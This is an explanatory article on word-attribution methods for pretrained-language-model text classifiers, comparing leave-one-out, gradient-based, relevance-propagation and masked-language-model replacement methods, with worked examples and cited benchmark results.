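# Explaining text classifiers with masked prediction and prompting

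## What is an attribution, and what can pretraining add to one?

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or online comments into toxic and harmless. From 2018 on, developers commonly built such classifiers on top of a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. These classifiers are often accurate, but they return only a class and a degree of confidence, without explaining how the words of the input led to that result. Attribution methods try to explain it by giving every word a score.

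*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) includes the example review "No reason to watch it.", which a sentiment classifier should label negative. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rare words, and punctuation marks. This review has six tokens, counting the full stop. The network then computes one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives class probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the result is 0.88 for negative and 0.12 for positive.

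An attribution score is a number attached to one token and one class. A positive score means the token counts for the class, a negative score means the token counts against it, and a score near zero means the token hardly matters. Negative scores are often the informative ones. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) looked for words whose removal helped a network reach the correct label. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The review is favourable, but the network evidently treated "skip" as it would in "skip this film".

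Such scores, usually displayed as a heat-map over the text, are claims about the classifier that can be false, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They also note that these heat-maps assume the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. The example review does not fit this assumption well. "No" conveys little about a film by itself, but it reverses the meaning of "reason to watch it", and any list of per-token scores has to divide that joint effect among separate words.

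### Masked prediction and two kinds of classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network of the same name, trained at Google on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The training procedure selected 15% of the tokens at random, and the network had to predict them from the text on both sides. The procedure replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special symbol, [MASK], replaced 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. This training task is called masked prediction, and a network pretrained on it is a masked language model. RoBERTa is a later model of the same type.

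In such a network, each token has a representation, a long vector of numbers that each layer updates based on the surrounding tokens. The final layer used in pretraining, the language-model head, takes the vector at the masked position and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 30,000 for BERT. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities too. Given "No reason to [MASK] it.", the head should put most of the probability on verbs such as "doubt" or "believe" and almost none on "purple".

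Fine-tuning is one of two ways to make a classifier from a pretrained model. The developer replaces the language-model head with a new classification layer, which reads the representation of a special token at the front of every input, and then trains the whole network on labelled examples. The new layer starts from random values, and Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters for a two-class task with the large version of RoBERTa, which is a lot to learn from, say, 32 labelled reviews. Devlin and colleagues noted that fine-tuning also creates a mismatch, because the [MASK] symbol appears in pretraining but never in the fine-tuning data. This matters when an explanation method replaces words with [MASK].

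The other way, prompting, keeps the head and rewrites the task as a gap to fill. A template adds fixed words around a blank. With the template "It was [MASK]." the example becomes:

"No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]."

A verbalizer then maps chosen vocabulary words, the label words, to the classes: "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The language-model head computes its score for each label word at the blank, by multiplying the vector at that position with a vector that belongs to the word and summing the products. Suppose, with invented figures, that "terrible" scores 9 and "great" scores 7. Softmax over these two words gives

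p(negative) = exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(7)) ≈ 0.88

and the prompt-based classifier labels the review negative. Only the difference between the two scores enters the result. "Boring" might have outscored both words without changing the class probability at all. So an attribution score for the negative class is, in this kind of classifier, a statement about how far a token tilts the blank towards "terrible" and away from "great".

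A classifier like this can work with no labelled examples. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives an example that places a template before the text ("Overall, it was a [MASK] movie. I love this movie.") and uses "good" and "bad" as label words. Gao and colleagues instead trained the network further on 16 examples per class, with the template added to each. This adds no parameters because the head's existing weights do the classifying. For natural language inference, where the classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they put the blank between the two sentences and used "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" as label words.

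However, label words need not make sense to a person. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to pick the prompt for a task on the sentiment of tweets, and it chose "ragged" and "soldiers" as the label words. They also compared explanations across the two designs. The prediction comes from the blank in one design and from the front token in the other, but for both they kept attribution scores only for the input tokens and left out the words of the template.

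### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness are two different ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people would highlight, or more loosely how convincing they find it. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. If a classifier relies on a spurious word, an explanation that highlights that word is faithful but may seem implausible to people.

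Many of Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so a classifier can learn to treat his name as evidence of a positive review, although the name expresses no opinion (Wang and Culotta, 2020, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*). In a simple classifier that Wang and Culotta fitted to film reviews, "spielberg" was among the strongly positive words, along with "masterpiece". Suppose such a classifier labels the review "A wonderful film by Spielberg" as positive mainly because of the name. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" will satisfy nearly everyone, since it is the word they would have chosen. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it gives no warning that the classifier may also label a negative review of the next Spielberg film as positive. Highlighting "Spielberg" would accurately show a fault in the classifier, but it would look like a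 fault in the explanation method.

Even very short texts can be misclassified this way. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a classifier that judged "Really good movie" to be negative. In its training data, "movie" went with low ratings and "film" with high ones, so a coefficient of −0.236 for "movie" cancelled the 0.231 for "good". This error is easy to trace because the classifier has one coefficient per word. BERT does not, so its users depend on attribution methods, and these disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to a single BERT classifier and a single film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that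 the classifier relied on famous names could not have used these scores to check.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which highlight looks right in such disputes can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the classifier reached its output would not need the explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark that includes film reviews in which annotators marked the supporting passages. These researchers likewise hold that agreement with those marks does not establish what a model relied on.

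An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see these highlights get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and takes its explanation at face value. Since every explanation simplifies, they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful ones.

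### Taking words away

The most direct way to learn whether an output depends on a word is to remove the word and run the classifier again. Li and colleagues did this systematically for neural networks that process language, and the method now goes by the name leave-one-out. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, write it as

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

where x is the full text, x₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th token, f is the probability of the class under examination and aᵢ is the attribution score of the token. Return to the example, again with invented figures. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.30 when "No" disappears, "No" scores 0.58. If it falls to 0.87 when "it" disappears, "it" scores 0.01. Had the probability risen, the score would have been negative. With two classes the scores for "positive" are the same numbers with the signs reversed, because the two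 probabilities always add up to one.

The method runs the classifier n + 1 times for a text of n tokens. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it works for both fine-tuned and prompt-based classifiers. Some versions preserve the text's length by replacing the token with a neutral filler, such as a vector of zeros or the symbol for an unknown word. Others compare log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. All of them test one token at a time, so their scores can be misleading when a text repeats itself. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", either word alone may be enough to keep the label negative, so both get low scores even though the label depends on the pair.

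Removing tokens can also test attribution scores produced by another method. The deletion test removes a text's tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the class probability after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should drop quickly. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area is better. Pham and colleagues stop after removing a fifth of the tokens, which is four in a twenty-token sentence.

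DeYoung and colleagues use a related measure called comprehensiveness, which is the original probability of the predicted class minus its probability after all the highlighted words are removed. A high value suggests that the highlighted words mattered. Its counterpart, sufficiency, measures the drop in probability when only the highlighted words are kept, so a small drop is better. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to avoid relying on human opinion about the highlight, and none of these measures relies on it.

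But a text with words removed may be an out-of-distribution input, which *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines as one not drawn from the data distribution used in training. The probability may then fall because the text is unlike the classifier's training data, whether or not the missing word mattered to the class.

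*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the worry with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the filler token that normally pads short texts to a common length lowered the probability to 0.890. Leave-one-out therefore attributes 0.089 of the positive probability, or about 2.5 in log-odds to base 2, to a comma, which is unlikely to be evidence of a good film.

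Pretraining can help here because a masked language model can predict what else might have filled a gap. In input marginalization, Kim and colleagues use these predictions as replacements, so the classifier sees a more natural sentence each time. The language-model head can also be used to read representations. *PromptExplainer* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies it to every input token as well as the blank, and derives attribution scores from the vocabulary words it returns. If a model can answer questions, one can also ask it which words decided the class and treat its answer, called a self-explanation, as an attribution.

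## How do gradient-based and relevance-based methods score the same words?

Leave-one-out runs the classifier once for every token, each time with that token left out of the text. Gradient-based and relevance-based methods start from the whole text and trace the output back through the network's computations to the tokens. This usually takes less compute for long texts, but it requires access to the network's weights.

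### Gradient times input

A network first looks up a vector, called the embedding, for each token, then computes its output f from the coordinates of these vectors. The gradient of f with respect to one coordinate is the rate at which f changes when that coordinate changes very slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all coordinates of all tokens in one backward pass.

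Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the products for a token:

aᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is the k-th coordinate of the i-th token's embedding. The idea comes from linear models. If f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is the coefficient w₁, and w₁x₁ is exactly what x₁ adds to the output. For a deep network, which is not linear, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the product a reasonable starting point and no more. Some researchers, including Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, take the length of the vector of products instead of the sum. A length has no sign, so such scores cannot show whether a token counts for or against the class.

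Gradient scores are unreliable where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a function common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

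Class probabilities flatten out as they approach one, so their gradients become small. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) scored the words of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled negative. Deleting a word changed the probability by as much as 1, but the largest score from gradient times input was 0.00011. One remedy is to explain the logit, the raw class score before softmax. The open-source library *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) uses logits by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes.

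### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a path that ends at the text. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this could be a black picture, and for text they suggest embeddings made up of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text:

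aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is a single coordinate, and a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

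This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Suppose the classifier gives the review "No reason to watch it." a probability of 0.88 for negative and the baseline 0.50. The scores for the review's tokens then add up to 0.38. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. With two classes, no baseline can bring both probabilities near zero, since they add up to one.

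The main practical weakness of Integrated Gradients is the choice of baseline. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left the method out of their comparison partly because users normally have no correct answer to tune it against, and partly because it needs extra computation.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties they think any attribution should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their internals differ. Among methods that integrate gradients along a path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But axioms leave room for judgement. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients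 from zero assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while a method based on Shapley values, from the economics of cost sharing, assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that each uniqueness result of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee useful scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if its input changed. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of its scores for each network. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear.

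### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit of one class among the input tokens by passing it back through the model one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, where it divided the output among pixels.

For an ordinary layer, neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where xᵢ is the value of neuron i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, the neurons below it receive

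Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with no bias and a relevance of 8. The two neurons then receive relevances of 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would have received 12 and −4. Relevance passes unchanged through a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU.

The rule enforces conservation, a stricter version of completeness. The relevance in every layer, and across the tokens at the end, must add up to the same logit. Arras and colleagues point out that conservation is exact only when all biases are zero, because a bias absorbs part of the relevance. In a linear network, the shares equal both the leave-one-out scores and gradient times input. Wu and Ong cite a proof that the basic version of LRP and gradient times input agree, up to scaling, in networks of linear layers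 and ReLU functions.

### Why transformers break simple propagation

BERT, RoBERTa and nearly all later language models are transformers, networks that multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. The basic LRP rule does not cover such products. The function f = x₁ · x₂ shows the difficulty at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6.

The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, so gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 2 · 3 = 6. Similarly, x₂ gets 3 · 2 = 6. The two scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each factor gets credit for the whole product.

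Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline follows the path (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, so x₁ scores 2 · 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 · 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, which is the correct total.

Another option is to treat x₁ as a constant gate. The function then becomes 2 · x₂, which is linear, so x₂ gets a score of 6 and x₁ gets 0. This also conserves the output, but treating x₂ as the gate would reverse the scores, and the function itself provides no reason to prefer either choice.

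| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| x₁ as a constant gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split of the product | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, setting a factor to zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Leave-one-out agrees with gradient times input here, since removing either factor eliminates the whole output. A method that conserves the output and one that predicts the effect of a removal can therefore give different scores even when both work as intended.

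Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, where each position collects information from the others. Leaving out some fixed weights, the new vector at position j is a weighted sum

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector of token i and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of position j's attention that goes to token i. The layer computes these weights afresh for every text. It compares a query vector made from position j with a key vector made from each token, and softmax turns the results into shares. Both factors of pᵢⱼxᵢ therefore depend on the text. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient times input generally fails to conserve relevance in these layers. Some attention layers may then count for too much or too little in the explanation.

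Layer normalization is a worse offender. This step subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range. If all the values double, the standard deviation doubles too and the result hardly changes. The gradient in that direction is therefore almost zero, and so is the sum of gradient times input. Ali and colleagues derive

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

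where Var[x] is the variance of the values and ε is again a small constant. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total gets through. Individual scores need not vanish, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

Earlier work handled these parts with approximations. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted relevance propagation to transformers to rank attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not propagate relevance all the way to the input words. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used a linear approximation of softmax and normalization around a chosen point.

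Ali and colleagues' solution is to use constant gates. While computing the explanation, they treat the attention weights pᵢⱼ and the normalization factor 1/√(ε + Var[x]) as fixed numbers. Both steps are then linear, and the ordinary rule applies. For attention it becomes

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′pᵢ′ⱼ] · R(yⱼ)

A programmer only needs to block the gradient at these two places and then run gradient times input, which takes no longer than before. In their tests, the sum of the scores then followed the output closely, apart from small discrepancies that they attributed to biases.

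The drawback is that no relevance flows through the attention weights. If the word "No" mattered mainly by changing the attention weights at other positions, it would get no credit for that. Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP in 2024 to include this route. As Arras and colleagues explain, it splits the relevance of every product equally between the two factors, so in x₁ · x₂ each factor gets 3. AttnLRP passes the attention weights' half back through softmax, then splits it equally again between the queries and keys. At softmax, it uses the equivalent of gradient times input, which does not conserve relevance. One justification is that softmax returns positive shares even if all its inputs are zero, so part of its output resembles a bias.

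An equal split also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gives 12 to x₃ and 6 to each of the others. A network that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first gives 12 to x₁ instead. Both networks compute the same function, so the different scores violate implementation invariance. The paper also compares two small image classifiers with identical weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. These classifiers had no softmax, which in a real transformer comes between the two products and prevents such reordering. The experiment therefore establishes a defect in the rule but does not measure how much the defect harms an explanation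 of BERT.

### Two attention-based baselines

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, and two methods that build on them serve as baselines in many later comparisons. Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), combines the weights of all layers by multiplying their matrices:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

where A⁽ˡ⁾ holds the attention weights of layer l and Ã⁽ˡ⁾ the combined weights from that layer down to the input. Suppose the front token of a fine-tuned classifier directs 0.6 of its attention to "reason" in the second layer, and the position of "reason" directed 0.5 of its attention to "No" in the first. That route adds 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 to the score of "No". The original version also accounts for residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged.

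Rollout ignores the content that attention carries and what the other layers do with it. Its scores are never negative and don't depend on the class, so "positive" and "negative" would get the same heat-map. Chefer and colleagues (2021) make the scores class-specific by weighting the attention with information about the class. One version of their method combines attention with relevance propagation, and the other combines it with gradients of the class output with respect to the attention weights. In effect, an attention weight counts for more if changing it would change the output for that class. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) describes the last step of the relevance version as a rollout of these weighted scores.

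### Points between words

Harbecke and Alt object to any use of gradients to explain text classifiers. A photograph is still a photograph if one pixel becomes very slightly brighter, but text is discrete, so a point very close to the embedding of "good" is generally not the embedding of any word. They argue that the network's behaviour around such points does not necessarily show how the classifier treats language. They would analyse a classifier only on texts that could occur.

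A defender of gradients can reply that the network computes a function of vectors that is defined at every point, whatever the vectors mean. The gradient of that function at the embeddings of a real review describes the computation that produced the label. Poché and colleagues note that a gradient is the limit of ever smaller perturbations, so it does not require any particular unnatural text.

This reply seems right but limited. A user who asks why a review came out negative often wants to know what would have happened with a different word, and even the nearest other word is some distance away in embedding space. The function can bend over that distance, so a gradient that is accurate at the original word can still predict the effect of a replacement badly. The reply is also a weaker defence of Integrated Gradients, which depends on many points between the zero baseline and the text. Sundararajan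 and colleagues suspect that Shapley values may produce artefacts, because they require mixtures of input and baseline that can be very different from the training data. Much the same suspicion applies to the straight path of Integrated Gradients when the input is text.

Harbecke and Alt compared the scores of several methods with those of their own, which replaces words with a language model's guesses. Across three tasks, the average correlation with their method ranged from −0.03 to 0.02 for gradient times input, from 0.15 to 0.35 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.25 to 0.60 for plain deletion. These correlations show that the methods measure different things, but not which one is wrong. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that the field has no general test for explanations.

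### How well do they work?

Arras and colleagues reviewed the studies that introduced Ali and colleagues' rules, AttnLRP and a third decomposition method, ALTI-Logit. Each study reported that its new method did best, but they did not all compare against the same alternatives, so these results call for caution.

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting from a text of unknown-word symbols and restoring the real tokens, highest-scored first. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, a random order scored 0.664, rollout 0.713, Chefer and colleagues' gradient version 0.821, gradient times input 0.847 and the full method 0.908. The normalization rule alone scored 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855, so nearly all of the improvement came from normalization. On IMDB, a set of longer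 film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.920 and the full method 0.939, so gradient times input can evidently rank words rather well even though it badly violates conservation.

In Wu and Ong's experiments on four sentiment datasets, deleting words in the order given by gradients, gradient times input or relevance propagation lowered BERT's accuracy in similar ways, while an order based on attention alone did little better than chance.

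You et al. (2025) measured how closely these scores match leave-one-out scores for BERT. They also ran deletion tests, removing either the lowest-scored or the highest-scored tokens first. The table gives the gap between the two results. A larger gap is better, because removing the lowest-scored tokens first should preserve the output.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
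|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights (Ali and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Integrated Gradients did badly despite its theoretical credentials. On IMDB, removing the tokens it scored lowest did more damage than removing those it scored highest. Neither of the two versions of relevance propagation was clearly better. The version that holds attention weights constant matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on the short SST texts. You and colleagues attribute this mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule in the middle and later layers. For example, when attention is spread evenly by default, the rule can assign relevance to tokens that contributed nothing. On the deletion gap, however,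 AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and slightly behind on IMDB.

Agreement with leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. On IMDB, both versions of relevance propagation achieved about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is weakest when text is repetitive, and long reviews tend to repeat their verdict. You et al. add that removing tokens, which they did by masking them in the attention layers, may produce unfamiliar inputs.

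Evidence on newer models is thinner and less direct. Arora and colleagues (September 2026) tested gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP on four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The goal was to find the internal components that a model needs for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their own method, which learns by trial which components it can disable, beat all three by a statistically significant margin. It trains on much the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so we would expect it to lead, but the size of the lead suggests that gradients miss a good deal of what matters inside these models. The experiment did not test whether they miss as much when scoring the words of a review.

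## How can a masked language model's guesses measure a word's importance?

Removing a word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so leave-one-out scores can mostly reflect how the classifier handles broken grammar. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that rates every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." positive, but removing either "a" or "masterpiece" breaks the grammar and changes the rating to negative, so both words get high scores. In a negative review, the rating stays negative whichever word is removed, so every word scores zero.

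Two methods from 2020 fill the gap with plausible words predicted by BERT's language-model head. They are OLM (occlusion and language modelling), by Harbecke and Alt, and input marginalization, by Kim and colleagues.

### Averaging over likely words

The two methods share one quantity, the average class probability over possible replacements:

mᵢ = Σᵥ q(v) · f(x with v in place of xᵢ)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, f is the classifier's probability for the class in question, and q(v) is the probability that BERT gives to v at position i after [MASK] replaces the i-th token. The classifier receives only complete sentences, never [MASK]. The original word is one of the candidates, and often the most likely one.

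OLM subtracts this average from the original probability:

aᵢ = f(x) − mᵢ

Input marginalization compares log-odds instead:

aᵢ = log₂[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂[mᵢ / (1 − mᵢ)]

OLM gives the same score, 0.089, to a fall from 0.979 to 0.890 and a fall from 0.550 to 0.461. In log-odds, the first fall is about 2.5 and the second about 0.5. OLM scores always lie between −1 and 1, while log-odds scores have no limit.

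The two groups also compute the average differently. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 random replacements for each word, with likelier words coming up more often, and average the classifier's outputs. This leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 in each score. Kim and colleagues go through the candidates systematically:

1. Overwrite the i-th token with [MASK] and let BERT compute a likelihood for each of its 30,522 vocabulary entries.
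2. Discard every candidate with a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ or less.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the gap, run the classifier, and multiply the class probability by the candidate's likelihood.
4. Add up the products and divide by the total likelihood of the candidates that remain.
5. Subtract the log-odds of the result from the log-odds of the original probability.

Kim and colleagues' formula includes the division in step 4, but their pseudocode omits it. Without the division, the discarded candidates would count as if they had reduced the class probability to zero. If they held just 1% of the likelihood, a token whose replacements did not change the class probability would still score nearly 0.6 at an original probability of 0.979.

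### Two worked examples

In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", overwriting the second comma with the padding token gave the comma a score of about 2.5. BERT's guesses for the same position include "a", with a likelihood of 0.009, and "not", with 0.002. The classifier rates the sentence positive with probability 0.977 when "a" fills the gap and 0.457 when "not" does. Suppose the comma itself holds all the remaining likelihood, 0.989. The average is then

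m = 0.989 · 0.979 + 0.009 · 0.977 + 0.002 · 0.457 ≈ 0.978

and the comma's score is 5.54 − 5.47, or about 0.07. The figure of 0.989 is an assumption, since other candidates must hold some small share. Nearly all of the 0.07 comes from "not", even though "not" has a likelihood of only one in 500. The comma scores low mainly because BERT is almost certain that a comma belongs there.

The opposite happens with the first word of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier labels negative with near certainty. BERT has little to go on in this position. The 16 most frequent replacements make up only 43 of the 100 samples, and these are some of them:

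| Replacement for "forced" | Times drawn | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| sweet | 2 | 0.00019 |
| quiet | 2 | 1 |

Over those 43 samples, the average probability of "negative" is about 0.55, so "forced" would score about 0.45. Deletion and the gradient-based methods that Harbecke and Alt tried gave the word no such importance. A developer would probably want to know that the classifier evidently keeps its negative label when "forced" is missing but switches to positive when "sweet" replaces it, despite "thoroughly condescending" at the end.

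The outputs in this table are nearly all close to 0 or 1, and an average hides this. Harbecke and Alt therefore propose a second measure, OLM-S, which is the standard deviation of the class probability over the replacements:

sᵢ = √( Σᵥ q(v) · [f(x with v in place of xᵢ) − mᵢ]² )

For the 43 samples it is about 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. OLM-S depends only on the words around the original word. It measures how much the classifier's output could vary at that position, so a word can have an OLM score near zero and a high OLM-S. Such a word has a roughly average effect on the output compared with its likely alternatives, some of which would have changed the label.

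### Important compared with what?

These scores measure a word against its likely alternatives, so they can look wrong at first. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, scores the words of "good film, but very glum.", which the classifier rates positive with probability 0.98. "Glum" gets a positive score for the positive class, even though it isn't praise, because BERT's most common replacement for it is "bad", which came up in 26 of 100 samples and lowered the probability to 0.003. These samples alone add about 0.25 to the score of "glum".

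Kim and colleagues regard this kind of comparison as an advantage. In a negative review that calls a film a "bit" disappointing, their method gives "bit" a negative score for the negative class, because an alternative such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. Replacing the word with a vector of zeros did not reveal this effect.

A word that the context almost determines gets a low score. In "one of the best films of the year", BERT might put nearly all its probability on "best". The average output would then hardly differ from the original, and "best" would score close to zero even if the classifier's decision depended entirely on it. Harbecke accepts this. He defines the score as the information that a word adds for the classifier, and a word that is predictable from the rest of the sentence adds little.

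That definition is coherent, but it isn't what users usually mean when they ask which words the classifier relied on. A classifier may use "best" without using the words that make "best" predictable. Deleting "best" would show this, whereas replacing it with BERT's guesses would mostly put "best" back. Repetition makes the problem worse. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", masking "tedious" leaves "dull" in the text, so BERT will tend to predict other unfavourable words.

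Scoring several words together helps with repetition. For two tokens, Kim and colleagues mask both positions and get BERT's likelihoods for the first. They then insert a candidate there and get the likelihoods for the second. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives the weight of the pair:

q(u, v) = q(u | both positions masked) · q(v | u inserted, second position masked)

In the example, this removes "dull" and "tedious" together, so neither can influence the guess for the other. It also works for tokens that are far apart and for groups of more than two.

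### Scores that cancel across classes

Harbecke and Alt also propose a new axiom, class zero-sum, which requires each token's scores for all classes to add up to zero. With two classes, a token's score for one class is the negative of its score for the other, as already seen in leave-one-out scores. The motivation is that whatever a word adds to one class it must take away from the others. If a method gave "wonderful" a positive score for both classes, the user wouldn't know which class the word supports.

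OLM satisfies this axiom because the class probabilities add up to one for the original text and for every replacement, so the differences between them add up to zero across the classes. Leave-one-out does too. Input marginalization satisfies it when there are two classes, since the log-odds of p and 1 − p differ only in sign, but not always when there are three.

The class zero-sum axiom conflicts with completeness as Bach and colleagues use the term, where a class's scores add up to its whole probability. Under the axiom, each token's scores sum to 0 across the classes, so the total over all tokens and classes is 0. But completeness requires that total to be 1, because the class probabilities sum to 1.

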